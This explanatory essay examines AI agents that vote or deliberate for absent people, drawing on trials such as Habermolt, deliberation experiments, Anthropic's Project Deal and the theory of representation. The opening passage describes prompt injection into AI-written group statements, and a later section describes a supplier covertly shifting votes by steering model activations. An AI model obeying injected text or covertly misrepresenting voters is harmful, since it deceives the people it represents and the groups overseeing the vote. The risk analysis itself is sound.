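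A member can also target other people's stand-ins. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for an AI system in ordinary-looking text, such as a comment on the roof with an added instruction to ignore objections. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on AI-written group statements, using opinions from a British experiment in 2023. The attacks' success depended on how the group's opinions were divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. The proposed defence combines a detector for injected instructions, a step that turns each opinion into a structured summary, and further training of the model that writes the statement.

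### Duplicate agents

A stand-in is very easy to copy. In the vote on the rent, 12 extra agents voting no would turn a result of 56 to 45 in favour into 57 to 56 against. A co-operative can guard against this by accepting one ballot for each member on its list, but an open online consultation has no such list and needs some way to verify who is behind each agent without exposing that person's opinions. Gudiño-Rosero cites work on cryptographic methods for this.

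In the simulations by Shah and colleagues, each stand-in votes on behalf of one person and can't pass that vote on. This avoids a known problem with liquid democracy, where a few people can collect many votes because voters may give their vote to someone else, who may pass it on again. If one voter delegates to a second and the second to a third, the third casts three votes.

One ballot per member doesn't guarantee independent votes, however. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that models of mixed groups of people and machines usually treat the artificial agents as independent. But agents may act together because one company owns them or they serve the same interest group. Suppose a tenants' campaign offers members a ready-made profile, and 20 of them use it for their stand-ins. If those members know what the profile contains,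 using it is much like following a party's voting advice. If they think it reflects their own answers, the campaign effectively controls their 20 votes. The board should require anyone who supplies shared instructions to disclose them to the members concerned and to the meeting.

### Influence by the supplier

The company that supplies the model could do more damage than any member because it can affect every stand-in at once. It could change the outcome by switching only a few votes. Suppose all 101 stand-ins were perfect and the motion would pass by 56 to 45. If the supplier switched six of them from yes to no, the motion would fail by 51 to 50. Because 94% of the stand-ins would still vote correctly, the results of an ordinary accuracy test would not look alarming.

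Qi and colleagues show how this could happen, though they were trying to make the models fairer. In one experiment, they instructed Claude not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. In the 2020 data, Claude overestimated the Democratic share among Native American voters by 12.4 points without the instruction and by 25.8 points with it. That group had only 89 people, so the figures are rough. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 84.7% to 85.0%.

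In another experiment, the researchers altered Llama's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This switched 315 people's votes to the Democrat and 52 to the Republican. The error in the overall Democratic share grew from 1.4 to 6.6 points, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. A supplier who wanted to favour one side could use the same technique, and a customer who saw only the prompts and votes would have no direct sign of it.

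Gudiño-Rosero argues that competition between suppliers reduces this risk because people can switch to another model. He also calls for rules on open code and open data so that outsiders can inspect the system. Both remedies are incomplete, because few members could tell when to switch, and an open model may still depend on a company or government for funding. Majumdar and colleagues also ask who decides what information goes into each stand-in, whether the voter alone or also experts and other outside sources.

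The co-operative itself could lock the model's version and instructions before anyone knows the motion, and keep a copy of both. It could also run the same records through a second supplier's model. Agreement between the two would be weak reassurance, since different models share many errors, but a large difference would be a clear warning. If the models disagree on enough members' votes to change the result, the board should ask those members how they want to vote.

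## What happened when people let AI agents deliberate for them?

In 2026, two research teams let members of the public have an AI agent take part in a discussion for them. Low and colleagues opened their platform, Habermolt, to anyone. Anthis and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, ran an experiment with 746 people. In both trials, each person's agent interviewed them and then argued for them in a discussion with other agents. Neither trial tested the agents on held-out questions, so the results are better evidence of how people used and liked their agents than of whether the agents represented their views correctly.

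### How Habermolt works

If the member in flat 14 joined Habermolt, her agent would start by chatting with her. Its instructions are to keep messages short, ask one question at a time and save anything she reveals about her values. It keeps these notes in a single document, its memory, which it takes into every discussion.

She then chooses how often the agent looks for open discussions. Each time, it joins those where it judges that it has enough information about her, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences without consulting her. She may not know about most of the discussions it joins. If she sends it to a particular discussion, it first interviews her about the topic. People can also connect their own agents, running on any model, to the platform.

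Every agent can read all the opinions and propose a statement for the whole group to adopt. The agents then rank the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner by comparing the statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one wins, but sometimes none does. Suppose that among 101 agents, A beats B by 60 to 41, B beats C by 65 to 36, and C beats A by 55 to 46. The method then compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the lowest winning vote in it. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 60, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of only 55, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because A's direct victory has a strength of 60 and the only chain from B to A includes C's 55-vote victory, so A wins.

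A discussion has no rounds and stays open until its creator closes it. When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing ranking, recalculates the winner and lets the other agents move it the next time they check in. Until they do, the result depends partly on positions the platform assigned.

The member can edit everything her agent has produced, including its memory, opinions and rankings, and the platform then recalculates the result. Each week, the platform also emails her about the recent action by her agent that a language model estimates is most likely to misrepresent her. The model can only compare each action with the agent's memory, so if the memory is wrong, an opinion that repeats the mistake will look accurate.

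By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations, in which 159 agents gave 2,404 opinions. That is about 15 per agent, probably more than most people would have written themselves.

### Opinions that sounded alike

Low and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent that works from memory represents its user as well as one that has just interviewed the user on the topic. They had no independent record of what the users thought, so they measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were. A program turned each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match.

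| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent that the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

The most extreme case was a discussion in which 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had a substantial memory of their user, so a lack of information about the users doesn't explain the repetition. In general, opinions from agents with longer memories were slightly more like the others, with a correlation of 0.15. Opinions from agents that ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were no more varied.

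Similarity is only an indirect sign of misrepresentation. If most members of the co-operative want the roof repaired, accurate stand-ins should write similar opinions. Varied opinions can also all be inaccurate. If the stand-ins for flats 14 and 30 swapped texts, the average similarity would stay the same, but both members would be misrepresented. The score also reflects wording, and Habermolt's instructions require every opinion to state a clear position in the first sentence, give the strongest reason in the second and avoid hedging.

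The comparison with topic interviews is also limited because people who sit through an interview on a topic probably care more about it than people whose agents join on a schedule, and they may have more distinctive views. Low and colleagues argue that differences between users can't fully explain the gap, but the comparison included only 33 opinions from topic interviews. Still, 36 identical openings are hard to attribute to agreement among users, and the digital twins in the mega-study were also too alike. The model most likely filled gaps in the memories with its default view. To confirm this, the researchers would have to ask users for their own opinions before showing them what their agents wrote.

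### Agreeable statements and useful ones

A group also needs a result it can act on. "Rents should stay fair while the building is properly maintained" might please all 101 members of the co-operative, but the treasurer couldn't set a rent from it. "The board will raise rents by 8% in January and put a tenth of the increase into a hardship fund" is far more useful but also far easier to oppose.

Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's method with nine others on ten of the platform's discussions. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the results. Each read an agent's memory and opinion, then chose between a method's statement and a baseline that one model had written from all the opinions. The judges also rated how actionable each statement was, with 1 meaning a pure principle, 2 a direction without specifics, and 4 a commitment from which a civil servant could draft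 a regulation.

| Method | Preferred to the baseline (GPT / Claude) | Actionable, out of 5 (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt: agents write and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes the statement, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Baseline | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |

Habermolt's statements were the most representative by this measure, but they were vague. Low and colleagues conclude that a designer has to trade representativeness against specificity. The size of that trade-off depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 mini strongly preferred the baseline to the specific statement, while Claude rated the specific statement almost as highly as Habermolt's. The test used ten discussions and no human judges, so it isn't clear how much users would have disliked a more specific statement.

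In their later account of the project, Low and Duys compare the ranking to a popularity contest, which favours bland statements that nobody objects to. The research team suggests, as one remedy, having a model rewrite the winning statement in more specific terms. That might help the treasurer, but somebody would then have to choose the 8% and the date. The agents would also need to rank the new version, because they had approved only the vague one.

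### Few people corrected their agents

The main safeguard in Habermolt's design is people's right to revise the opinions their agents submit. Of the 91 people whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked, and the platform's records don't show which. Low and Duys suspect that people don't bother to check when the result won't change anything. The two had treated revision as an afterthought but came to see it as the most important part.

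Suppose about a quarter of the co-operative's 101 stand-ins, roughly 25, are about to vote wrongly, and 9% of members check theirs before the count. If members with faulty stand-ins are as likely to check as anyone else, they will correct about two votes. The other 23 members had the same right to correct their stand-ins but didn't check, so their wrong votes will be counted, and the board would be mistaken to treat their silence as approval.

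*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes a similar safeguard for company votes. Shareholders would get notifications of how their AI representatives voted and why, and could then correct misreadings or update their preferences. Habermolt already offered most of this, so its results are a reason for caution about relying on the safeguard. Large shareholders might check more often, but many small shareholders would have little reason to.

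Habermolt users told their agent what was wrong with an opinion and asked for a rewrite in only 12 cases. Some wanted weaker claims, such as calling AI "supporting" infrastructure instead of "essential". Some wanted the agent to mention a second consideration that it had left out. One couldn't understand the opinion and asked for simpler language. The first two complaints may partly result from the platform's instructions, which forbid agents to use "however" or present both sides. This rule is meant to prevent balanced summaries that could have come from anyone, but it also removes qualifications that a person really holds.

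Users kept the rewritten opinion in nine of the 12 cases, twice after adding substantial passages by hand. In the other three, they gave up. One of these users had objected that central planning failed in the Soviet Union, and the agent conceded the point about history but kept arguing for world government. About half of the corrections followed a special email that pointed people to their agents' riskiest opinions, so users would probably have made fewer without it.

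People correct a description of themselves more when somebody takes them through it. In Fell's interviews about household energy, each participant reviewed a description of themselves before their agent used it. Participants added information more often than they corrected it, and many of the corrections toned down praise. One participant, described as environmentally responsible, replied that "whether I really am is another matter". But corrections didn't always change what the agent did. Some agents kept supporting a social tariff until their descriptions stated outright that the person preferred other kinds of help. An agent given that statement is hardly predicting the person's view, because the person has already supplied it.

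When the member in flat 14 corrects her agent's memory on Habermolt, only its future opinions change. If it has made the same mistake in 15 discussions, she has to find and fix each one herself, so the most active agents create the most work. The platform also can't tell whether she is correcting an error or has changed her mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking her which it is, and storing the agent's memory as separate notes instead of a single document, so that the platform can link each note to the opinions based on it.

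Higher stakes would give people a reason to check their stand-ins, but would also make any unchecked error more harmful. A co-operative could avoid this problem by running stand-ins alongside a real vote without counting the stand-ins' votes. Members would care about the subject, and comparing their ballots with the stand-ins' votes would reveal the errors.

### Which agents got their way

Before they recruited any people, Anthis and colleagues ran thousands of discussions among agents that represented 368 invented Americans. In the first 1,000, groups of five drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. The agents agreed too easily, as in other simulated debates, and every discussion ended at the earliest round allowed. The policies were also very similar, and 916 of the 1,000 required a human to approve some kinds of action. The invented people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their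 own groups' policies, but also in 69% of other groups' policies.

The researchers therefore switched to a task with unavoidable conflict. Five agents had to divide a budget among four priorities on a topic such as privacy or deepfakes, and a neutral agent, the Policy Writer, drafted a new budget after each round. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers compared the final budget *g* with the one its person wanted, *p*:

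similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |*p*<sub>k</sub> − *g*<sub>k</sub>|

Here *k* runs over the four priorities. Suppose the member in flat 14 wants to spend 40% of the repair budget on the roof, 30% on the lift, 20% on the boiler and 10% on the bicycle shed, and the group gives each 25%. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80 points.

In 5,947 of these discussions, the researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions, their speaking order and the models behind them. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, spoke later in each round or stated exactly what percentages their person wanted. Exaggerating those percentages worked less well than stating them accurately. Logical arguments did no better than emotional ones. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least, while GPT-5.6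 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came between them.

A second set of 6,000 discussions, with five Gemini models, confirmed the effects of the instructions and speaking order. Final budgets were 6.2 points closer to an invented person's wishes when that person had an agent in the group. Each extra ten words per message brought the budget another 0.36 points closer, or about 3.4 points over the tested range of 5 to 100 words. Each step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness added 0.34 points, or about 3.1 from the most to the least cooperative. Speaking last instead of first added 1.75 points.

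These effects are large enough to matter for fairness. If the member in flat 14 asks her stand-in to be brief and polite, and a neighbour tells his to be long-winded and stubborn, the neighbour will probably get more of what he wants, whatever the merits of his case. If everybody does the same, the advantage should largely disappear, but the discussion will be longer and more bad-tempered. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, though they haven't tested this. The co-operative could also rotate the speaking order and give every stand-in the same length limit and model.

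### How 746 people rated their agents

The human part of the study used the same budget task. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics. Each person took part in three processes, in random order and on different topics:

- In direct discussion, they joined a group chat with four AI agents that played invented people, while the Policy Writer drafted the budget.
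- With an agent, they answered three questions about the topic, and the agent then spoke for them in the group.
- With a single AI, they gave a similar interview to the Policy Writer, which also read four interviews with invented people and then wrote the budget alone.

At the end, people rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10, with their agent at 6.9 and with the single AI at 6.1. The researchers also asked about satisfaction during and after each process. In a separate questionnaire on fairness, people answered questions such as whether the process had been free of bias and whether they had influenced the result.

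Anthis and colleagues summarise the results by saying that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in fairness. These figures put the single AI at 0% and direct discussion at 100%, then locate the agents between them. The published differences, in standard deviations, show where the percentages come from:

| Measure | Agent above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of gap recovered |
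|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, final rating out of 10 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |

The 68% matches the questionnaire result, which is the most favourable of the three for satisfaction. The last figure differs slightly from 82%, presumably because of rounding. The remaining difference in fairness between agents and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance.

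Neither percentage is a share of people or a measure of how good the agents were in absolute terms. If the single AI had been less popular, the agents would have recovered more of the gap without being any better. It would be useful for the member in flat 14, who can't attend, to compare an agent with having no say or with giving a neighbour her proxy, but the study included neither option.

Direct discussion was also an odd comparison, because all the other participants were AI agents. Some people found it hard to keep up with them. When the researchers asked whether people would prefer having an agent or a discussion among humans, they split about evenly, but they had to imagine the human discussion. A meeting with neighbours might be more satisfying than either process, or much more unpleasant.

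Unlike the member in flat 14, who would be absent, the participants had just given the interview, and they rated the process after each round of their agent's discussion. Most thought the agent had represented them accurately, though one felt it had been "steamrolled". As Fell's study showed, such approval isn't evidence of accuracy, especially here, where nobody's money or rent depended on the result.

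The agents had less power than a stand-in that votes. They could suggest what their person might accept but were instructed not to accept or reject proposals, and the Policy Writer set the final budget. Even so, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate the process. Participants with less cooperative agents more strongly preferred being represented to taking part directly, so a company competing for users would have a reason to make its agents less cooperative.

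Taking part also affected people's own views. Participants divided the budget themselves before and after each process, and their answers changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after their agent's discussion. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The study had no group that answered twice without a discussion in between, so some of the change in both cases may be ordinary inconsistency.

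For a discussion meant to help people think, 1.5 points seems a small loss from letting an agent do the talking, but these people followed the discussion as it happened. Someone whose agent joins 15 discussions that she never reads will learn nothing from them. Low and Duys accept that people sharpen their views and build civic habits by arguing things through, and that sending an agent instead could let those skills decay.

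### A market with real goods

The closest trial inside an organisation was a market rather than a group decision. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell. The agents then negotiated without checking back with the employees. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees honoured them.

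Anthropic also ran three copies of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, people with Opus completed about two more deals, and Opus sold the same items for $3.64 more. Opus got $65 for a broken bicycle that Haiku sold to the same buyer for $38.

People hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one of these two markets and by Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split not clearly different from chance. Researchers can compare prices in a market, but a member whose stand-in argued badly for the hardship fund would have no such figure,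 so she would find it even harder to tell that she had been poorly represented.

Telling agents to bargain hard made no clear difference to sales or prices, whereas telling them to be uncooperative did make a difference in the budget discussions. The two tasks are so different that neither result settles what would happen in a rent negotiation. The agents also had little information about people's circumstances. One bought its owner the same snowboard he already had, which suggests that it had identified his taste correctly but not whether he needed another snowboard.

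The volunteers all worked for Anthropic, which made the agents, and nearly half said they would pay for such a service. But Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work without human approval in the real world.

### Public bodies

Governments widely use AI in public consultations, but mostly to process what people have said themselves. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, a joint report with the OECD, examines 50 cases from 22 countries. Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) lists the report's nine types of use, which include translation, moderation, facilitation and sense-making (finding patterns in large numbers of comments). None of the nine is an agent that speaks for a particular citizen. The closest is simulation, which doesn't have to represent a specific person.

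The examples are correspondingly modest, and in both, the opinions came from people themselves rather than from AI models of them. In Cambridge, UK, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse responses to a 2024 consultation. In Finland, more than 18,000 people took part in a national consultation through Polis, a platform that groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements.

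## Does accurate prediction give the right to speak for someone?

Public bodies could have several reasons for not letting an AI model speak for a particular citizen, and better models would remove only some of them. Suppose the stand-in for the member in flat 14 always votes as she would have voted, gives the reasons she would have given, and changes its position whenever she would have changed hers. She doesn't know it exists. The board built it from her old emails and a maintenance survey, and has been counting its votes for a year. Every motion has had the same result as if she had been there, but she would still have good reason to be furious when she found out.

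### Standing for a person and acting for her

In her still influential book *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin defined representing as making someone present again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin separated several views of how this happens. A representative may stand for people, either by resembling them or by serving as a symbol they accept. She may also act for them, in which case what matters is what she does on their behalf. On a formal view, all that matters is how she got the position and whether people can hold her to account.

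Accuracy tests measure how closely a stand-in resembles a person, so even a perfect score would not give it the right to vote for them. Pitkin thought that resemblance left no room for accountability. Thomas Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (2019) draws a similar distinction between acting for someone and portraying someone as something. Two models that predict the votes of the member in flat 14 equally well might still portray her differently, one as a worried neighbour and the other as a careful saver.

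The right to speak for someone comes from authorisation, the process by which a representative acquires the power to act for them. In the co-operative, a member would normally authorise someone by signing a proxy form. Authorisation doesn't depend on how well the representative performs, so a neighbour who holds her proxy and votes foolishly is still her proxy. Even a stand-in that predicted her votes perfectly would need her authorisation to cast them.

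Accountability comes afterwards, and the political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two meanings of it. Voters can punish a representative, usually by removing her, or they can require her to explain what she did and why. Mansbridge argues that if a representative already wants what the voters want, it makes more sense to choose her carefully than to watch her closely, but that she should still explain herself, ideally in a conversation that lets both sides find out whether they still agree. Explanation suits an AI stand-in better than punishment does, because software can't be punished by deleting it. But a language model can generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it voted, so the member would also need a log of the model's inputs and outputs.

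A stand-in can gain influence without authorisation if people treat it as the member's voice. The philosopher Wendy Salkin calls this audience conferral, and the board did it when it recorded the model's statements as hers. Salkin proposes a test for when an audience may treat someone as speaking for a group. It must be reasonable to believe that the speaker knows enough, the speaker must be willing, the group must have authorised the speaker or be ready to do so, and there must be no other objection. Even perfect accuracy mainly helps with the knowledge condition. Salkin does accept authorisation that a group would give, but her test is for informal speakers, who influence an audience without holding a formal position, and casting someone's ballot should require more than that.

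### Three kinds of consent

The case against the board's secret stand-in can be put as a short argument:

1. A vote is the member's own only if she casts it or lets someone cast it for her.
2. A prediction of her vote is something that other people make, however accurate it is.
3. So a correct prediction doesn't turn the stand-in's vote into hers.

Even if the board's model also correctly predicts that she would have agreed to the arrangement, she hasn't agreed to it. Similarly, a bank that correctly predicts you would accept a loan can't take one out in your name. Doctors do rely on predicted wishes when a patient is unconscious and can't be asked, but the board could have asked her.

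*Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) calls this danger simulation without participation. In one example, a clinic tests treatments on a model of a patient called Diego and then acts on Diego himself. If the model predicts that Diego would accept a treatment plan, the staff may treat the prediction as his acceptance. Institutions may prefer such simulations because real participation would be slower or more expensive, or because participants might resist. A perfect model of the member in flat 14 would predict every objection she would raise, but it couldn't knock on her neighbours' doors and organise them against the board.

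Consent to a stand-in can cover quite different things:

| She consents to | For example | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model of herself | The board may use her interview and past votes to predict her answers | Whether anyone may count a prediction as her vote |
| Representation on a topic | The stand-in may vote for her on rent and repairs until June | Other topics, and deals she couldn't have foreseen |
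| A particular agreement | She accepts an 8% rise with a hardship fund | Any later change to the terms |

Someone who answers a survey has agreed to the first at most. *Cognitive Digital Twins* calls models built from data that people never meaningfully agreed to provide "shadow twins", and the board's model is one. Consent matters at this stage even if nobody plans to use the model in a vote. Gudiño-Rosero warns that the detailed political records digital twins need could also help a government monitor, influence or control citizens. A more accurate model would be more useful for these purposes too.

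Requiring the third kind of consent for every decision would be too strict. A proxy lets the holder vote without consulting the absent member each time, and the result binds her like everyone else. But if a deal placed a special obligation on her, such as a personal loan to the roof fund, the board should get her own agreement. The employees in Anthropic's market honoured their agents' deals, but they had signed up to do so, and the goods were worth little.

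### The case against AI representatives for voters

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, examine projects that use language models to represent voters by predicting their preferences, including those by Jarrett and colleagues and by Gudiño-Rosero. They judge these projects by six democratic values. Citizens should have equal standing, control those who exercise power over them, and be able to take part. Losers should have reason to accept the result, people should be able to change their minds by dealing with one another, and the group should use what its members know.

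Lazar and Manuali thought the models of the time too unreliable, but they set this aside to consider agents that worked well. They concede that such agents could follow people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, with little effort from citizens, and they think the experiment is worth running. Their objections are about what would still be missing.

The first depends on two premises: that taking part in political life is good in itself, and that nobody can do it by sending an AI agent. If both are true, a stand-in can protect the member's influence on the rent but can't give her the good of taking part.

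They also object that the projects treat preferences as fixed. They accept that further rounds of questions could solve this, but the member would still never meet the people who disagree with her or come to see the matter from their side. Suppose her flawless stand-in hears the surveyor and switches from 4% to 8% with a hardship fund, as she would have done. She comes home still wanting 4% and learns that her vote went to 8%. The vote matches the opinion she would have formed if she had attended the meeting. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) points out that people who deliberate become more willing to accept results they did not initially want. She has had no such preparation. The better a stand-in simulates the effect of a discussion, the further its vote may be from what its person thinks that evening. The co-operative could reduce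 this gap by sending her the surveyor's findings before the count.

Lazar and Manuali doubt that losers would accept decisions made with AI representatives, because nobody can inspect how a language model reaches a group's decision, whereas people can see how they lost an ordinary majority vote. This is a good objection to letting a model decide for a group, but it applies less to stand-ins that vote for absent members. If a board counts 101 ballots in public, everyone can see how the votes produced the result, and only how the stand-ins chose their votes is unclear. Still, a member who loses by 51 to 50 could fairly ask for proof that the absent members wanted what their stand-ins voted for.

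Their last worry is about knowledge. Political argument brings out facts that nobody had recorded, and people who take part in public life sometimes propose ideas that nobody had considered. Lazar and Manuali doubt that agents would vary as much as the people they replace. Even a stand-in that perfectly matched its member's views would have no information about a new crack in her ceiling until she mentioned it.

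Lazar and Manuali's argument is about formal public decision-making in societies where power is unequal and disagreement runs deep. They say that equality and authorisation matter much more when the state uses force than when a group sets conversational norms for a chatbot. They favour using language models to help citizens find information and follow public debate. They also allow that there may be more to say about AI representatives, though "on first principles it seems a bad idea". Their argument therefore leaves room for stand-ins in some kinds of group. A housing co-operative has no police, but it decides what people pay for their homes, so much of the argument still applies to it.

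### Responsibility and political skill

Suppose the stand-in for flat 14 agrees to end the hardship fund after two years in return for a smaller rise. When the fund ends, a neighbour has to move out, and the members want to know who agreed to end it.

1. Whoever makes a concession for someone else should answer for it, and should bear some cost if it was careless.
2. The stand-in can produce an explanation but bears no cost.
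3. The member knew nothing of the concession, the supplier never saw it and the board merely recorded it.
4. So nobody answers for it.

The third premise is the weak one, because rules can assign responsibility in advance. Investment regulation offers an example. Brian Daly, an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (the American financial regulator), said in January 2026 that investment advisers may use AI to help decide how to vote clients' shares. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that he also said systems able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgement. ESG Dive reports from the same speech that advisers must make sure any such use meets their duties of transparency, auditability and consistency. The adviser can't blame the software. A co-operative could similarly decide that a member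 who authorises a stand-in accepts its votes, as she would a human proxy's, and that the supplier answers for faults in the system. If she hadn't authorised the stand-in, there would be no basis for holding her to its votes.

The remaining objection is that people may lose the ability to govern themselves, which Gudiño-Rosero calls political deskilling. People learn about a motion partly because they have to vote on it. A stand-in they trust removes this reason, so they will probably learn less. The member in flat 14 would then become a worse judge of her stand-in's work. Her record would also become less useful, because she would eventually stop forming the opinions the system is meant to predict.

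This is a forecast, and the trials so far were too short to test it. In the trial by Anthis and colleagues, each person took part in a single session. The loss would also vary, since a member who chairs the repairs committee has much more skill to lose than one who has never read a motion.

### Which objections would better accuracy answer?

| Objection | Would a more accurate stand-in answer it? |
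|---|---|
| It misstates her view | Yes |
| Stand-ins are more alike than people | Yes, if they match people's reasons as well as their votes |
| Losers have no reason to trust the count | Only if they can check the accuracy for themselves |
| She never agreed to it | No |
| She misses the discussion | No |
| Nobody answers for its concessions | No, though it would make fewer bad ones |
| She loses political skill | No, and the loss could be greater because she has less reason to check |

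Developers can work on the first two. The others depend mainly on the group's rules for admitting stand-ins and on what would happen to the absent member without one.

### What is the alternative?

Objections about participation compare a stand-in with a member who attends, reads the papers and argues, which many people can't do. Enríquez and colleagues, who oppose handing civic responsibilities to machines, point out that public meetings favour people with time, confidence and a talent for speaking, and shut out shift workers, working parents and people who speak the language less well. Even if deliberation is valuable in itself, the member in flat 14, who works nights, gains little from it if it always happens during her shift.

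But AI can also help people take part without standing in for them. Enríquez and colleagues would use it to summarise long debates, translate them and prompt people to reflect, and leave the judgement to citizens. If a one-page summary and a vote by phone would let the member decide for herself, the co-operative should offer those first. Anthis and colleagues suggest cases where this won't work, such as technical questions that would take training to understand, or decisions based on information that a company or government can't readily share. For instance, the board might have a list of tenants in arrears. A stand-in could use the list without showing it to the member, but then she couldn't fully check its reasons.

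Some people also stay away on purpose, and *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) lists low trust in democratic processes among the reasons for abstaining. The political theorist Suzanne Dovi argues that absence can itself advance people's interests. If a dozen members boycott a meeting to deny it a quorum, stand-ins that attend in their place would defeat the boycott. Perfectly accurate stand-ins would also be absent, but only if the board had given them that option.

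Another reply is that human representatives are imperfect too. Lazar and Manuali accept that politicians often represent their voters badly, and relatives predict what patients want no better than a crude rule does. Low and colleagues note that any form of representation means decisions are made for people rather than by them. These are fair responses to the objection that stand-ins make mistakes. They are less convincing on responsibility, because a neighbour who misuses the member's proxy can apologise and will have to keep seeing her afterwards.

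Permission that the member can withdraw does more to answer the objections. If she chooses the topics, sets an end date and can cancel before any count, the argument from consent no longer applies, and it becomes much easier to say who is responsible. A clause buried in the tenancy agreement wouldn't count as real permission, and neither would a choice between a stand-in and no vote. Permission also has to be ongoing. The philosopher Iris Marion Young described democratic representation as a movement between moments of authorisation and moments of accountability, and a signature from five years ago provides only authorisation. Since few people on Habermolt ever revised what their agents wrote, a co-operative might do better to let permission lapse unless the member renews it. Gudiño-Rosero also wants citizens to control the model, code and data behind their twins.

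Finally, some decisions mainly need information about preferences. If the board is deciding when to open the laundry room, it needs little more than a good estimate of what members would like, and taking part in the decision would do little for most members' civic development. The board would need members' consent to model them, but it wouldn't have to claim that anyone had voted. It would be a problem if the board later presented the estimate as a mandate.

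### Shareholders whose votes others already cast

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* describes shareholder voting, where most owners' views go unheard. Many people hold shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote on their behalf while knowing little about what they want. Some large managers now let investors choose a voting policy, but in a pilot at Vanguard only 2% of eligible investors did so. The policies were ready-made packages, so someone who supports climate proposals except in her own industry had no suitable option. Another idea is an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors, which would allow proper discussion but leave out millions of others.

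The proposal is to give each investor an AI representative trained on her stated preferences. For each motion *k*, it estimates the probability π<sub>i</sub> that investor *i* would vote yes, and the fund adds up these estimates:

support = Σ *v*<sub>i</sub>π<sub>i</sub>, where *v*<sub>i</sub> = *s*<sub>i</sub> / Σ *s*<sub>j</sub>

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is the amount she has invested, so *v*<sub>i</sub> is her share of the fund. Suppose three investors hold 50%, 30% and 20%, and their chances of voting yes are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9. Weighted by share, support is 54%. The proposal also allows the fund to round each estimate to a yes or a no first, which gives 70%. If the fund then casts all its shares with the majority, 100% go to yes. The unrounded figure is an estimate of opinion in which nobody has cast a vote. Rounding exaggerates support in this example, but it gives each investor a definite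 vote that she can inspect and correct.

The worry that stand-ins will make people disengage is weaker for shareholder voting because individual investors already engage so little. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* suggests that stand-ins could even increase engagement by explaining surprising votes and drawing an investor's attention to the few motions she cares about, though nobody has yet shown that they would. The proposal differs from what fund managers have begun to do. ESG Dive reports that in January 2026, JPMorgan Chase's asset management arm announced it would use AI in place of outside advisers on votes at American listed companies. That system helps the manager vote and doesn't represent individual investors.

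The proposal suggests testing AI representatives in shareholder voting and later extending them to political representation and lawmaking. Some lessons would carry over, such as how often people correct a stand-in and whether explanations lead them to trust it too much. But the justification for using a stand-in applies much less well to politics. An investor's stand-in replaces a fund manager who would otherwise vote her shares, so she gives up very little. In an election, nobody casts a non-voter's ballot, so a stand-in would add a new vote. Shareholders' votes also depend on how much money they have invested, while citizens are supposed to count equally. An investor who dislikes the result can usually sell her shares, but a citizen still has to obey the law.

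The co-operative is more like a state than a fund in that its members have one vote each and leaving means finding another home. But its rules may already let a member like the one in flat 14 give her proxy to whoever chairs the meeting. If so, a stand-in she has authorised would replace someone who may barely know her, and the shareholder argument would apply to her almost unchanged.

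## What evidence would justify letting a stand-in take part?

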